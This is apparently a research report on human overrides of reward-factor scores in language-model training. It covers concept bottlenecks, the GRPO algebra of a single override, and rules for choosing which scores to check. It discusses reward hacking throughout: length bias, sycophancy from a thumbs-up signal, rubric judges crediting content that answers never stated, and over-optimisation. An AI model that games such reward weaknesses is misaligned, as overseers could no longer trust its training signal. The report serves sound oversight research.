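# Human correction of reward-factor scores as a means of overseeing language-model training

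## What a reward factor is and what it means to correct one

A large language model first learns to continue text, then goes through further training that shapes how it answers people. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, assigns the reward in place of human judges, who could not read every answer.

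Building a reward model takes comparisons. People, or another language model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit the reward model so that the gap between the two rewards predicts the choice. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on prompt x is

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%; a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

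Training then applies the reward to new answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for instance, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers to each prompt from the model being trained, had a judge model score each one, updated the model on those scores and repeated the cycle. No one has to read anything for this loop to run, which makes it cheap but also lets a mistake in the reward go unnoticed for a long time.

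### Why a single number is hard to oversee

Conventional reward models still return one number per prompt and answer, as *RewardExplainer* (2026) notes. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical answer that gets a high reward, 40% of it due to helpfulness and 60% to length. Anyone who saw this split would suspect a bias towards long answers, which the total alone does not reveal. Training will exploit the bias, because writing more is an easy way to raise the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model being trained earns high rewards with answers that people do not prefer.

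Naming the components of a reward does not remove the problem if only their sum drives training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update made the model flatter users. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The developers knew what each component was but misjudged the balance between them.

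### Concept bottleneck models

The best-known example of letting a person correct a named value inside a model comes from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built classifiers of the form f(g(x)), where g predicts a list of human-named concepts from an image x, and f predicts the final answer from those concepts only. One of their two tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray, using ten clinical signs as concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts.

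A radiologist may notice that what the model took for a bone spur is an artefact of the image. She changes that one concept value, f runs again, and the severity grade changes accordingly. Researchers call this an intervention, but this report uses the plainer word "override". In the bird task, the models got roughly 3% of attributes wrong, which left three or four per photograph to override.

Making the models predict from the concepts alone reduced accuracy little. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network. On the birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

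The override works because the image affects the answer only through the concepts. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a network that predicts concepts and answer side by side from the same image, where editing a concept does not change the answer. If f receives both the concepts and the raw image, an edit has some effect, but the image still influences the answer directly. They also require the predicted concept to match the real one. If the value labelled "bone spur" mostly tracks something else, there is little reason to expect a sensible result from setting it to the true value for bone spurs.

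How f was trained also matters. Koh and colleagues trained f on true concept values in one version, on g's predictions in another, and jointly with g in a third. An f trained on g's predictions is fitted to g's quirks, and a value supplied by a human may differ from anything in its training data.

### The same structure in a reward

A reward factor is a named quality of an answer, such as honesty, that a system scores separately and feeds into the reward. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, carried the bottleneck over to rewards in this way. Their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model has a scorer f, which maps the prompt x and the answer y to a vector of factor scores c, and a combiner g, which maps the prompt to a vector of weights w. (The letters have swapped roles since Koh and colleagues.) The reward is the weighted sum

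r(x, y) = wᵀc = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K.

The paper uses ten factors (K = 10): helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each factor, the scorer gives an estimate and a variance, which indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

The weights depend on the prompt, so the same correction can affect the reward a great deal for one prompt and hardly at all for another. A safety score should have a large weight when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a maths exercise. Only the prompt bypasses the bottleneck. The answer affects the reward only through c, which is necessary for an override to work.

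An LLM judge based on GPT-4o compared pairs of answers on all ten factors, and Laguna and colleagues then constructed the overall preference labels as a linear combination of those factors. The ten factors therefore fully determine the preferences in their dataset. Human preferences may also depend on other factors, and if the factor set is incomplete, the reward can be wrong even when every factor score is right.

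Correcting a classifier also differs in purpose from correcting a reward, which limits how much the bird results can show about rewards. Correcting a bird attribute is meant to improve an answer that someone wants now, and anyone can check whether it did because the dataset records the true species. Correcting a factor score does not make the language model's answer any more or less honest. It changes only what the model learns from that answer in training, and no dataset records the true reward to check the correction against.

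### Attribute heads, prompted questions and rubrics

Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM produces factor scores differently. It adds a layer with 19 outputs, one per factor, to a frozen language model and fits the layer to ratings from eight datasets. A small gating network takes the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A reward model split into factors this way can still be accurate. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the single-number model that supplied its frozen base scored 83.6.

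Two details of ArmoRM would complicate an override, though. Helpfulness appears twice, once as human annotators rated it and once as GPT-4 did, so a person who corrects one helpfulness score leaves the other unchanged. And because most factor scores rise with length, the system subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one before adding them up. Changing the verbosity score before that step therefore changes the other scores too.

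Compositional preference models, introduced by Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, do not need a specially trained scorer. A general-purpose language model answers 13 prompted questions about a response, such as whether it is relevant, factual or too long, and a logistic regression on human preferences supplies fixed weights. In a forum summary of the same title, the team explains that each question goes into a separate context window so that the scorer has no information about how its score will be used.

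In one of the published examples, a model asked about the history of the Mona Lisa credited the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" of the late 18th century. The scorer gave this answer a factuality score of 0.278, on a scale where 0 is average. Any informed reader would want to lower that score. If an overseer lowered it to −0.851, the score given to a poor one-word answer elsewhere in the same examples, the total would fall by about 0.21, which is the change of 1.129 multiplied by factuality's weight of 0.187. Between two otherwise equal answers, that would raise the predicted preference for the other answer from 50% to about 55%.

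The name of one factor in the same examples, "fail-to-consider-context", is misleading. A full answer to a question about Java scores 2.117 on it, while the one-word answer "Robots" scores −0.239, so high values evidently mean that the answer did consider the context. An overseer who relied on the name alone would correct scores in the wrong direction.

In a rubric, the factors are written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 of them for each prompt, and an LLM judge decided whether an answer met each one. In their explicit version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An "Essential" criterion has a weight of 1.0, an "Important" one 0.7 and an "Optional" one 0.3. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same sum. If a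 rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets only the essential one gets 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, and so does an answer that meets only the other two. A person overseeing such a reward has to look at the individual verdicts, because the total doesn't show which criteria were met.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single grade, so there are no separate scores for anyone to override. This version gave their best results overall, which weakens the case for choosing the more correctable design on performance alone.

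### Four ways for a human to step in

Faced with the invented painter, an overseer could do any of four things, and they act on different parts of the weighted sum.

Overriding the score replaces one entry of c for one answer. It does not change the scorer, which may give the same undeserved credit to the next answer that invents a painter.

Relabelling and retraining is a persistent correction because it changes the scorer. People supply correct values for a batch of answers and developers train the scorer on them, which can shift all its later scores. Laguna and colleagues work this way, choosing which factor labels to acquire and retraining after each batch. They distinguish this from intervention because an intervention is meant to fix a problem immediately, whereas new training labels have to serve the scorer's quality over the long run.

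Rewriting the factor's definition changes what the scorer is supposed to measure. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and guidance for the grader. They revised ambiguous or overlapping items over several passes. For example, they score overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate items, so that a higher score always means more of one thing.

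Changing a weight alters how much a factor's score counts toward the reward, but not the score itself. Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to the preferences of the model Gemma 3 12B, which had ranked answers using the constitution as its guide. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the reward favored flattery, which the constitution explicitly discourages. Because the rubric scored sycophancy separately, the fault was visible without reading any answers, and penalizing sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the best answers from fixed pools, so the result does not yet cover live reinforcement learning. *QA-LIGN* (2025) similarly argues for splitting the reward because developers can then re-balance or drop whole principles without retraining a reward model.

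This report is about overrides, and the other kinds of correction are partly alternatives to them. If a reward errs in the same direction on thousands of answers, changing a weight or a definition corrects all of them at once, and fixing scores one by one seems inefficient. Overrides seem best suited to a scorer that is generally sound but wrong about a particular answer. The different kinds of correction can also support each other. A score that a human enters as an override can be used in the next round of retraining, and a run of similar overrides may show that a definition needs rewriting.

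### What the overseer hopes for

An overseer who can read factor scores hopes to see why an answer earned its reward, and to stop a wrong reward before it shapes the model. A case from OpenAI suggests that seeing why a reward was given is easier than stopping it in time. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality stood out, favouring the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

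A separate, named signal made the diagnosis possible. It is much less clear that overrides would have prevented the habit, because they can only catch errors that show in the answer under review, and this fault lay in the pattern across many answers. A reviewer who saw a single playful answer that mentioned a goblin would probably, and reasonably, have let the score stand.

For overrides to do useful work, three conditions have to hold, and the evidence has to test each of them.

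1. **The override changes the reward as intended.** The corrected score must reach the reward with the expected sign and size, and no duplicate factor or side channel may cancel it. The changed reward must also alter what the model being trained learns.

2. **The human's value is better than the scorer's.** Many methods for correcting concepts simply assume that somebody supplies the right value. *CraftAlign* (2026), a system for revising stories, drops that assumption on the ground that open-ended writing has no unique true set of feature values. Even where a right value exists, one answer may not reveal it. To score sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues had to generate fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and compare them with the original, and a human who reads only the original lacks that comparison.

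3. **People can check enough scores to matter.** Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each and 7 to 20 criteria per answer. One pass through those prompts produces between 2.2 and 6.4 million separate verdicts, so human reviewers would see a tiny share of them, and the benefit would depend heavily on which ones they saw.

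## What one override does to the training signal

When the combiner is a weighted sum, one line of algebra gives the effect of an override on the reward. The effect on the model being trained is harder to see, because training compares rewards with one another and averages over many answers. The derivations below are this report's own, based on published definitions and illustrated with invented numbers.

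### From one score to the reward

Suppose an overseer changes an answer's score on factor k by an amount d. Every other term of the sum stays as it was, so the reward changes by

Δr = w_k d.

In Laguna and colleagues' reward model, the weights depend only on the prompt, so w_k is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

If answer A leads answer B by m = r_A − r_B, lowering A's score on factor k puts B ahead only if the score drops by more than m / w_k. For example, suppose the weights are 0.3 for honesty, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.4 for factuality. If A scores 0.9 on all three, its reward is 0.90. If B's reward is 0.70, A's factuality score would have to fall by more than 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.5, to below 0.4, to put B ahead. Its honesty score would have to fall to below about 0.23. If a factor had a weight of only 0.2, no correction to A's score on it could reverse the order, since even a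 drop from 0.9 to 0 would lower the reward by just 0.18.

In a rubric with yes-or-no verdicts, an override can only flip a verdict. With n equally weighted criteria, one flip changes the reward by 1/n. As the number of criteria rises from 7 to 20, the range Gunjal and colleagues used, that change falls from about 0.14 to 0.05.

The identity fails for combiners that are not sums. In *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a judge gives each criterion separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If the scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9 and an overseer lowers the first to 0.5, the result is still 0.4.

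### From the reward to a group of answers

Many current systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The model being trained writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage:

a_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all score nearly alike. This leaves r_i − mean(r), which is easier to follow.

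Two more answers, C and D, have rewards of 0.65 and 0.55. The overseer changes A's factuality score from 0.9 to 0.2. A's reward falls by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, to 0.62, and the group mean falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage, mean subtracted | Advantage, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reviewed) | 0.90 → 0.62 | +0.20 → −0.01 | +1.36 → −0.16 |
| B | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0 → +0.07 | 0 → +1.12 |
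| C | 0.65 → 0.65 | −0.05 → +0.02 | −0.34 → +0.32 |
| D | 0.55 → 0.55 | −0.15 → −0.08 | −1.02 → −1.28 |

The override changed the training signal for B, C and D, although nobody reviewed them. Training would have discouraged C and now encourages it. If an override changes one reward by δ in a group of G answers, the mean-subtracted advantage of that answer moves by δ(1 − 1/G) and the advantage of every other answer moves by −δ/G. In a group of 16, the same correction would add only 0.0175 to the advantage of each unreviewed answer. Some systems compare each answer with the mean of the other answers only. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this multiplies all the advantages by G/(G − 1) and changes nothing else. In PPO, an older algorithm, the comparison value comes from a separately learned model, so an override at first affects only the reviewed answer.

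If the override is right, the side effect is welcome, because A's undeserved credit had raised the mean and so lowered the relative score of B, the best answer in the group. But B may contain the same mistake as A, in which case the override rewards B only because no one reviewed it.

Training discourages A only if its corrected reward falls below the average of the other three, which is 0.633. That requires a factuality score below about 0.23. If the overseer had entered 0.3, training would still have encouraged A slightly, even though A would have ranked behind B.

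Such reversals also occur with real judges. In one of Fan and Yoon's cases, a patient with a stent asks how often follow-up visits should be and whether that depends on the region. One of the rubric's criteria requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The judge credits this criterion even though the answer only remarks that guidelines differ between regions. When Fan and Yoon replayed recorded groups of answers, they found that removing a single undeserved award of this kind can flip the sign of an answer's advantage. Their result establishes that such reversals happen, but not how often.

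Dividing by the standard deviation has effects that an overseer could hardly guess from the score sheet. In the table, D moves closer to the mean, but training discourages it more strongly because the override has made the group's rewards more alike. Ties are the extreme case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group whose answers nearly all score the same contributes almost nothing to training, however many of them are wrong. If an overseer lowers one of 16 tied rewards, its advantage becomes −3.75 and each of the others gets +0.25. These values do not depend on the size of the correction, so a cut of 0.01 has practically the same effect as a cut of 0.5.

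*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes another variant, GDPO, which normalises each reward component separately within the group. The effect of an override then depends on how widely that factor's scores vary in the group, so w_k d no longer gives the size of the effect.

Because rewards are compared within a group, correcting a score can also make the signal worse. Suppose the scorer overstates factuality by 0.2 for all four answers. Every reward and the group mean are then 0.08 too high, so the advantages are still correct. If the overseer corrects only answer A, its reward becomes 0.82 and its advantage drops from the correct +0.20 to +0.14. Overrides therefore suit errors that differ between answers to the same prompt, while an error shared by the whole group should be corrected in every answer or in none.

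### Why a one-off override fades

The update to the model is an average. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write its direction as

E[a(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and the average runs over prompts and answers. An override changes a(x, y) for one group and leaves the rest of the average alone. In the main training run of Shao and colleagues, each question got 64 answers, the batch size was 1,024, and the model received a single update after each round of sampling. An overridden score in such a run has one chance to act, in one group among many. At the next round the model writes new answers, and an unchanged scorer makes the same mistake on them.

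Suppose a scorer makes one particular mistake on 5% of answers, over 1,000 updates with 1,024 answers each, giving about 51,200 wrong scores. An overseer who overrides one of them in every update corrects 1,000, or about 2%. If developers instead change the scorer after 100 updates so that it stops making the mistake, they prevent 90% of the wrong scores. A change that only halves the rate of the mistake still prevents 45%. These figures assume that the rate would otherwise stay at 5%. If the mistake raises rewards, training will make answers that trigger it more common, and the same number of overrides will correct a smaller share of the wrong scores.

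Scorer errors do seem to repeat in this way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using one LLM judge to score answers against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's verdicts on test questions. Across four training runs, they found 53,447 cases in which the judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. These cases fell into three patterns of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred content that the answer never stated, or gave credit for a loosely related point. The proportions barely changed during training. Individual overrides would have to correct the same few faults thousands of times.

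A correction can persist without a new scorer. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), for example, estimates a judge's error rates on a small calibration set and uses them to adjust all later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulated a judge that passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones. Adjusting every reward brought the results close to those of training on clean rewards.

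Persistence also has drawbacks. A mistaken change to the scorer repeats the error on every later answer, whereas the effect of a mistaken override fades. Even a good correction can go out of date as the model being trained changes. For this reason, Shao and colleagues tried continually retraining their reward model on fresh outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in.

### When a human verdict improves the scores

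Suppose that scores are yes or no, and that a human's verdict replaces the scorer's on every score selected for review. Let s be the scorer's error rate on the selected scores and h the human's error rate on those same scores. Before the review a fraction s of them is wrong, and afterwards a fraction h. The review reduces errors on average only if

h < s.

This holds even if the human and the scorer tend to fail on the same answers. When both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree, so the score doesn't change. The difference s − h is therefore the share of scores that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. The rule is equivalent to requiring that more than half of the verdicts the human changes go from wrong to right.

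Overrides reduce errors only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the scorer on the scores being reviewed, which can't be judged from the reviewer's general accuracy alone. Suppose the scorer is wrong on 10% of all scores and the reviewer on 15%. A thousand random checks would then raise the number of errors from 100 to 150. If the same reviewer checks only doubtful scores, on which the scorer is wrong 40% of the time and the reviewer 25%, a thousand checks would reduce the number of errors from 400 to 250. Doubtful cases are probably harder for people too, so human error rates must be measured to determine whether a real reviewer is more accurate than the scorer on them.

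The rule treats all errors as equally serious. If a false yes does more damage than a false no, or one criterion carries more weight than another, each error should be weighted by the damage it does. For graded scores, average squared error can replace the error rate.

Even a review that passes this test may make little difference to learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with answers that are either good or bad and a judge that passes or fails them. Let J be the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. If J is positive, training improves the model, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. Now let humans supply a randomly chosen fraction f of the rewards. The combined value is

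J = (1 − f) J_scorer + f J_human.

A judge that passes 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones has J = 0.7. If humans with J = 0.9 score 1% of the answers instead, the combined J rises to 0.702. Training was already going in the right direction, so this speeds it up only negligibly. If the judge had J = −0.1, the same humans would have to supply more than a tenth of all rewards to reverse the direction of training.

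### Why training finds the scores that are too high

The formula for J assumes that the scorer's error rates stay constant, but they may change during training. A score can be treated as the true value plus an error. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorer erred in its favour, so the top-scoring answers are over-scored on average, even if the expected error for a randomly chosen answer is zero. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of any score's lead over the average is expected to be error. With a spread of 0.1 for each, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will lead the average by about 0.25 on average, of which about 0.125 is error.

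In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that, in their experiments, optimising against a learned reward behaves much like choosing among independent, normally distributed values using noisy comparisons. They define over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. The standard demonstration is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained weaker reward models on its preferences. As optimisation moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

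Rubric rewards can fail in the same way. When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical conversations, the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. They also took 1,000 answers from training and deleted everything that a credited criterion required, leaving only generic statements. Their two training judges still credited 82.0% and 69.8% of those criteria. Training on this reward therefore does little to make a model include the required content.

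The strength of the scorer makes a large difference to how often it gives credit wrongly. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly denied credit for 6.8% when it graded ordinary outputs from before training. During training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that this judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and this share later rose to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

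Under the break-even rule, these figures mean that a person who checks the weaker judge's medical verdicts at random helps only if they are wrong less than 17.1% of the time. For the stronger judge, the limit is 8.0%. On newly credited criteria, a reviewer with a much higher error rate could still help. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use different voting rules and the reference is a panel of language models that agrees only imperfectly with human experts. Still, it fits the argument of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, that the result of training depends much more on the reward's accuracy among the best answers than on its average accuracy.

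Random checks remain useful for estimating how often the scorer errs overall, because reviewers cannot estimate this from a sample of suspiciously high scores. They also catch good answers that the scorer marks down. Such answers never appear among the top scores, and training makes answers like them rarer and so harder to find later.

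## How much simulated corrections gain, and which scores to correct first

If reviewers can check only a small share of factor scores, the gain depends heavily on which ones they pick. Most experiments on that choice use image classifiers and simulate the reviewer with a program. In this procedure, called an oracle correction, the program replaces the model's prediction for a concept with the value recorded in the dataset, then reruns the final step. The results therefore show what corrections gain when the reviewer's values always match the record.

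### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues ran the original experiment on their two tasks, grading knee x-rays and identifying birds. For the x-rays, they used a separate set of images to choose the order in which to correct the ten clinical signs, then followed that order for every patient. They measured the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and recorded grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two signs reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the values the program filled in came from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that one radiologist and the model could do better together than either alone. Koh and colleagues add that only studies with people could establish this.

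On the birds, a large gain required more corrections. Many of the 112 attributes describe the same property, as "red wing" and "black wing" both describe wing colour. The program therefore corrected whole groups of attributes at once, assuming that a person asked about the wing would name its colour. It went through the groups in random order, and many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the species in the photograph.

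Some models that were less accurate before correction gained more from it. On the x-rays, the version whose final step had learned from true concept values started slightly behind the others but finished ahead once all ten signs were correct. On the birds, one variant misclassified 22.4% of photographs before correction, compared with 19.9% for the usual jointly trained model, but corrections helped it more. The mismatch between predicted and true values explains only part of this. Koh and colleagues also replaced the small network that graded the x-rays with a single linear layer and found that accuracy before correction hardly changed but corrections helped less, which they could not explain.

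Most reward combiners are linear too, so overriding a score changes their rewards by a known amount. But a high score on a test such as RewardBench does not show whether the new reward is closer to the right one. To find out, developers would have to override some scores and measure the rewards again.

### Rules for choosing what to check

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six rules for selecting which concepts to correct. Each rule gives concept i a priority s_i, and the program corrects concepts from the highest priority down. Below, ĉ_i is the predicted probability that concept i is present.

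Random order is the baseline. It costs nothing to compute and makes no use of what the model knows about its own predictions.

Ranking by uncertainty puts the predictions nearest to 50% first:

s_i = 1 / |ĉ_i − 0.5|.

A prediction of 0.55 gets a priority of 20, and one of 0.95 gets a priority of about 2.2. The priority does not depend on whether the concept matters to the final answer.

Ranking by contribution does the reverse and leaves out doubt:

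s_i = Σ_j |ĉ_i · ∂f_j/∂ĉ_i|.

The sum runs over the possible answers j, and the derivative is how fast the output for answer j changes with the concept. A weighted-sum reward has only one output, and its derivative is the weight, so the priority is |w_k c_k|. This favours high scores on heavily weighted factors, which is useful during training because the highest scores tend to be too high. But a factor that the scorer wrongly sets to zero gets a priority of zero, so no reviewer will see it.

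Ranking by expected change takes both doubt and importance into account:

s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ is the current prediction, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to 0 or to 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The equivalent for a rubric with yes-or-no verdicts is the expected change in the reward, which is the criterion's weight times the probability that its verdict is wrong. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, an "Essential" criterion (1.0) with a 10% chance of error has about the same priority as an "Optional" one (0.3) with a 33% chance.

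A variant ranks concepts by how much a correction should reduce the uncertainty of the final answer. The sixth rule ranks them by their actual error, |ĉ_i − c_i|. No one can use this rule in practice, because it requires the true value c_i, but it serves as a reference for the others.

Chauhan and colleagues proposed another rule in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which Laguna and colleagues describe as combining a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the prediction. Shin and colleagues say this work partly accounts for the effort a correction takes. Effort changes which scores to correct first when some checks take much longer than others, as they do for reward factors.

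### What a good order saves

Shin and colleagues halved the error on the CUB bird images by correcting 12 attributes in order of uncertainty, compared with 43 in random order. With 20 corrections, random order reduced the error by less than 4% and the uncertainty ranking by more than 16%. They claim in their abstract that an informed rule can cut the error more than ten times compared with the baseline, for the same number of corrections. Large ratios are easy to get on CUB because correcting every attribute brings the error to zero, so the number of corrections needed is a safer guide. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs with 22 concepts, ranking by expected change did best, but by a smaller margin.

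The bird annotators took about 0.7 seconds per attribute, so 43 corrections would take about 30 seconds per photograph and 12 would take about 8 seconds. Computing the priorities adds little time. Ranking by expected change requires running the final step 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times here, which takes about 7 milliseconds. Recomputing a weighted-sum reward takes even less time. Estimating the uncertainty may take longer, because developers might have to run an LLM judge several times on each criterion if it returns only a yes or a no.

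Much of the advantage over random order disappears when the program corrects attributes in groups. To halve the error, random order needed 11 of CUB's 28 groups and the uncertainty ranking needed 7. A group contains four attributes on average, so random order still changes about as many attributes as before (44 instead of 43), while the uncertainty ranking goes from 12 to about 28. The priority of a group is the average over its members, and correcting a group because one attribute is doubtful also corrects several that were probably right. Ranking by contribution did no better than random order on groups. Groups can still save effort when a person can judge all their members in a single look.

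Something similar happens when people review a language model's answers. A reviewer who has read an answer to check its honesty can probably judge its readability in a few more seconds, so it may make sense to review whole answers rather than single scores. A result from Shin and colleagues also supports choosing among answers. They compared giving every photograph the same number of corrections with letting all photographs share one budget, and sharing worked better for most rules because easy photographs do not need their quota.

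The best rule also depends on the data. Shin and colleagues generated artificial datasets to vary one property at a time. Halving the error took two corrections with moderate noise in the inputs and 17 with extreme noise. In the noisiest data, ranking by uncertainty did worse than other rules. They suspect that uncertainty no longer tracks error when the predictions are very inaccurate. The rule based on the uncertainty of the final answer did worse than random order in one dataset but best of all the usable rules in another, where more of the classes were similar.

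For language-model rewards, a confidently wrong scorer seems the bigger danger. Fan and Yoon's judges kept crediting most criteria even when the answer no longer contained the required content. If such a judge is also confident, ranking scores by uncertainty directs reviewers away from these errors. Before relying on the scorer's uncertainty, developers could check a random sample of scores to see whether the uncertain ones are wrong more often.

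No order of correction helps with concepts that the model lacks. With half of the concepts hidden, the error on the artificial data was still about 13% after the program had corrected the other half. On SkinCon, the error was still about 29% after the program had corrected all 22 concepts.

### Getting more out of each correction

A different way to save effort is to change how the model responds to a correction. Most concept bottleneck models never encounter corrected values while they learn, so nothing in training prepares them for one. Zarlenga and colleagues addressed this in *Learning to Receive Help* by simulating corrections during training. They started from concept embedding models, in which each concept has two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The final step receives a blend of the two,

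p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻,

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p to 0 or 1. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the part of the training loss that concerns the final answer as

[CE(f(ĉ), y) + γᵀ CE(f(c̃), y)] / (1 + γᵀ).

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer y. The loss applies it to the prediction from the original concepts ĉ and again to the prediction from c̃, in which T of the concepts have their true values. The T in γᵀ is an exponent, and γ is at least 1. With γ = 1.1, a mistake after ten corrections counts about 2.6 times as much as a mistake before them. Another term in the loss trains the model to suggest which concept to correct next.

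Developers could train a reward model in the same way, by overriding factor scores at random during fitting and penalising wrong preferences both before and after the overrides. This method requires trustworthy factor values for the training pairs, which are expensive to obtain. It would help most where the combiner is more flexible than a fixed weighted sum.

Singhi and colleagues themselves look at how concepts relate to one another. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves all the others as they were, even though a bird with white wings is more likely to have a white belly. They add a small network, the realignment model, which takes the whole list of concepts after each correction and revises the ones that nobody has corrected yet:

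- for a corrected concept, the output is the value that the human supplied;
- for any other concept, the output is the network's new estimate.

To train the network, they simulate corrections one at a time and penalise it at every step for the distance between its estimates and the true concepts. This takes no labels beyond those the bottleneck already needed, and developers can add the network to a finished classifier. The uncertainty ranking then uses the revised estimates. For example, once someone has confirmed that the wings are white, the estimate for the belly is less uncertain, so the next check goes to an unrelated attribute.

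On the birds, the classifier reached its ceiling of 93.9% accuracy after about 16 corrections with realignment, rather than 24 without it. On a dataset of 50 animal species, it reached 98% after 12 corrections rather than 19. Realignment improved the concept predictions more than the final answers. For the animals, it took about 16 corrections, rather than more than 60, to cut the concept loss, a measure of how wrong the concept predictions are, to a tenth of its starting value. The gain was small on photographs of celebrities, where the models used only eight attributes and stayed below 38% accuracy even with all of them correct. Adding realignment to an intervention-aware model also helped, but less.

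Reward factors overlap at least as much as bird attributes. If a reviewer overrode one of ArmoRM's two helpfulness scores, a realignment model would revise the other as well. In Laguna and colleagues' list, a lower truthfulness score should usually come with a lower correctness score. But the learned relations between scores can go out of date. A model under training may begin to write answers that are fluent but false, and a realignment model fitted to earlier answers could then wrongly lower the coherence score when a reviewer justifiably lowers the factuality score. Singhi and colleagues also found that realignment trained on the uncertainty ranking worked less well when corrections came in random order, and human reviewers may follow no fixed order.

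### Results from 2026

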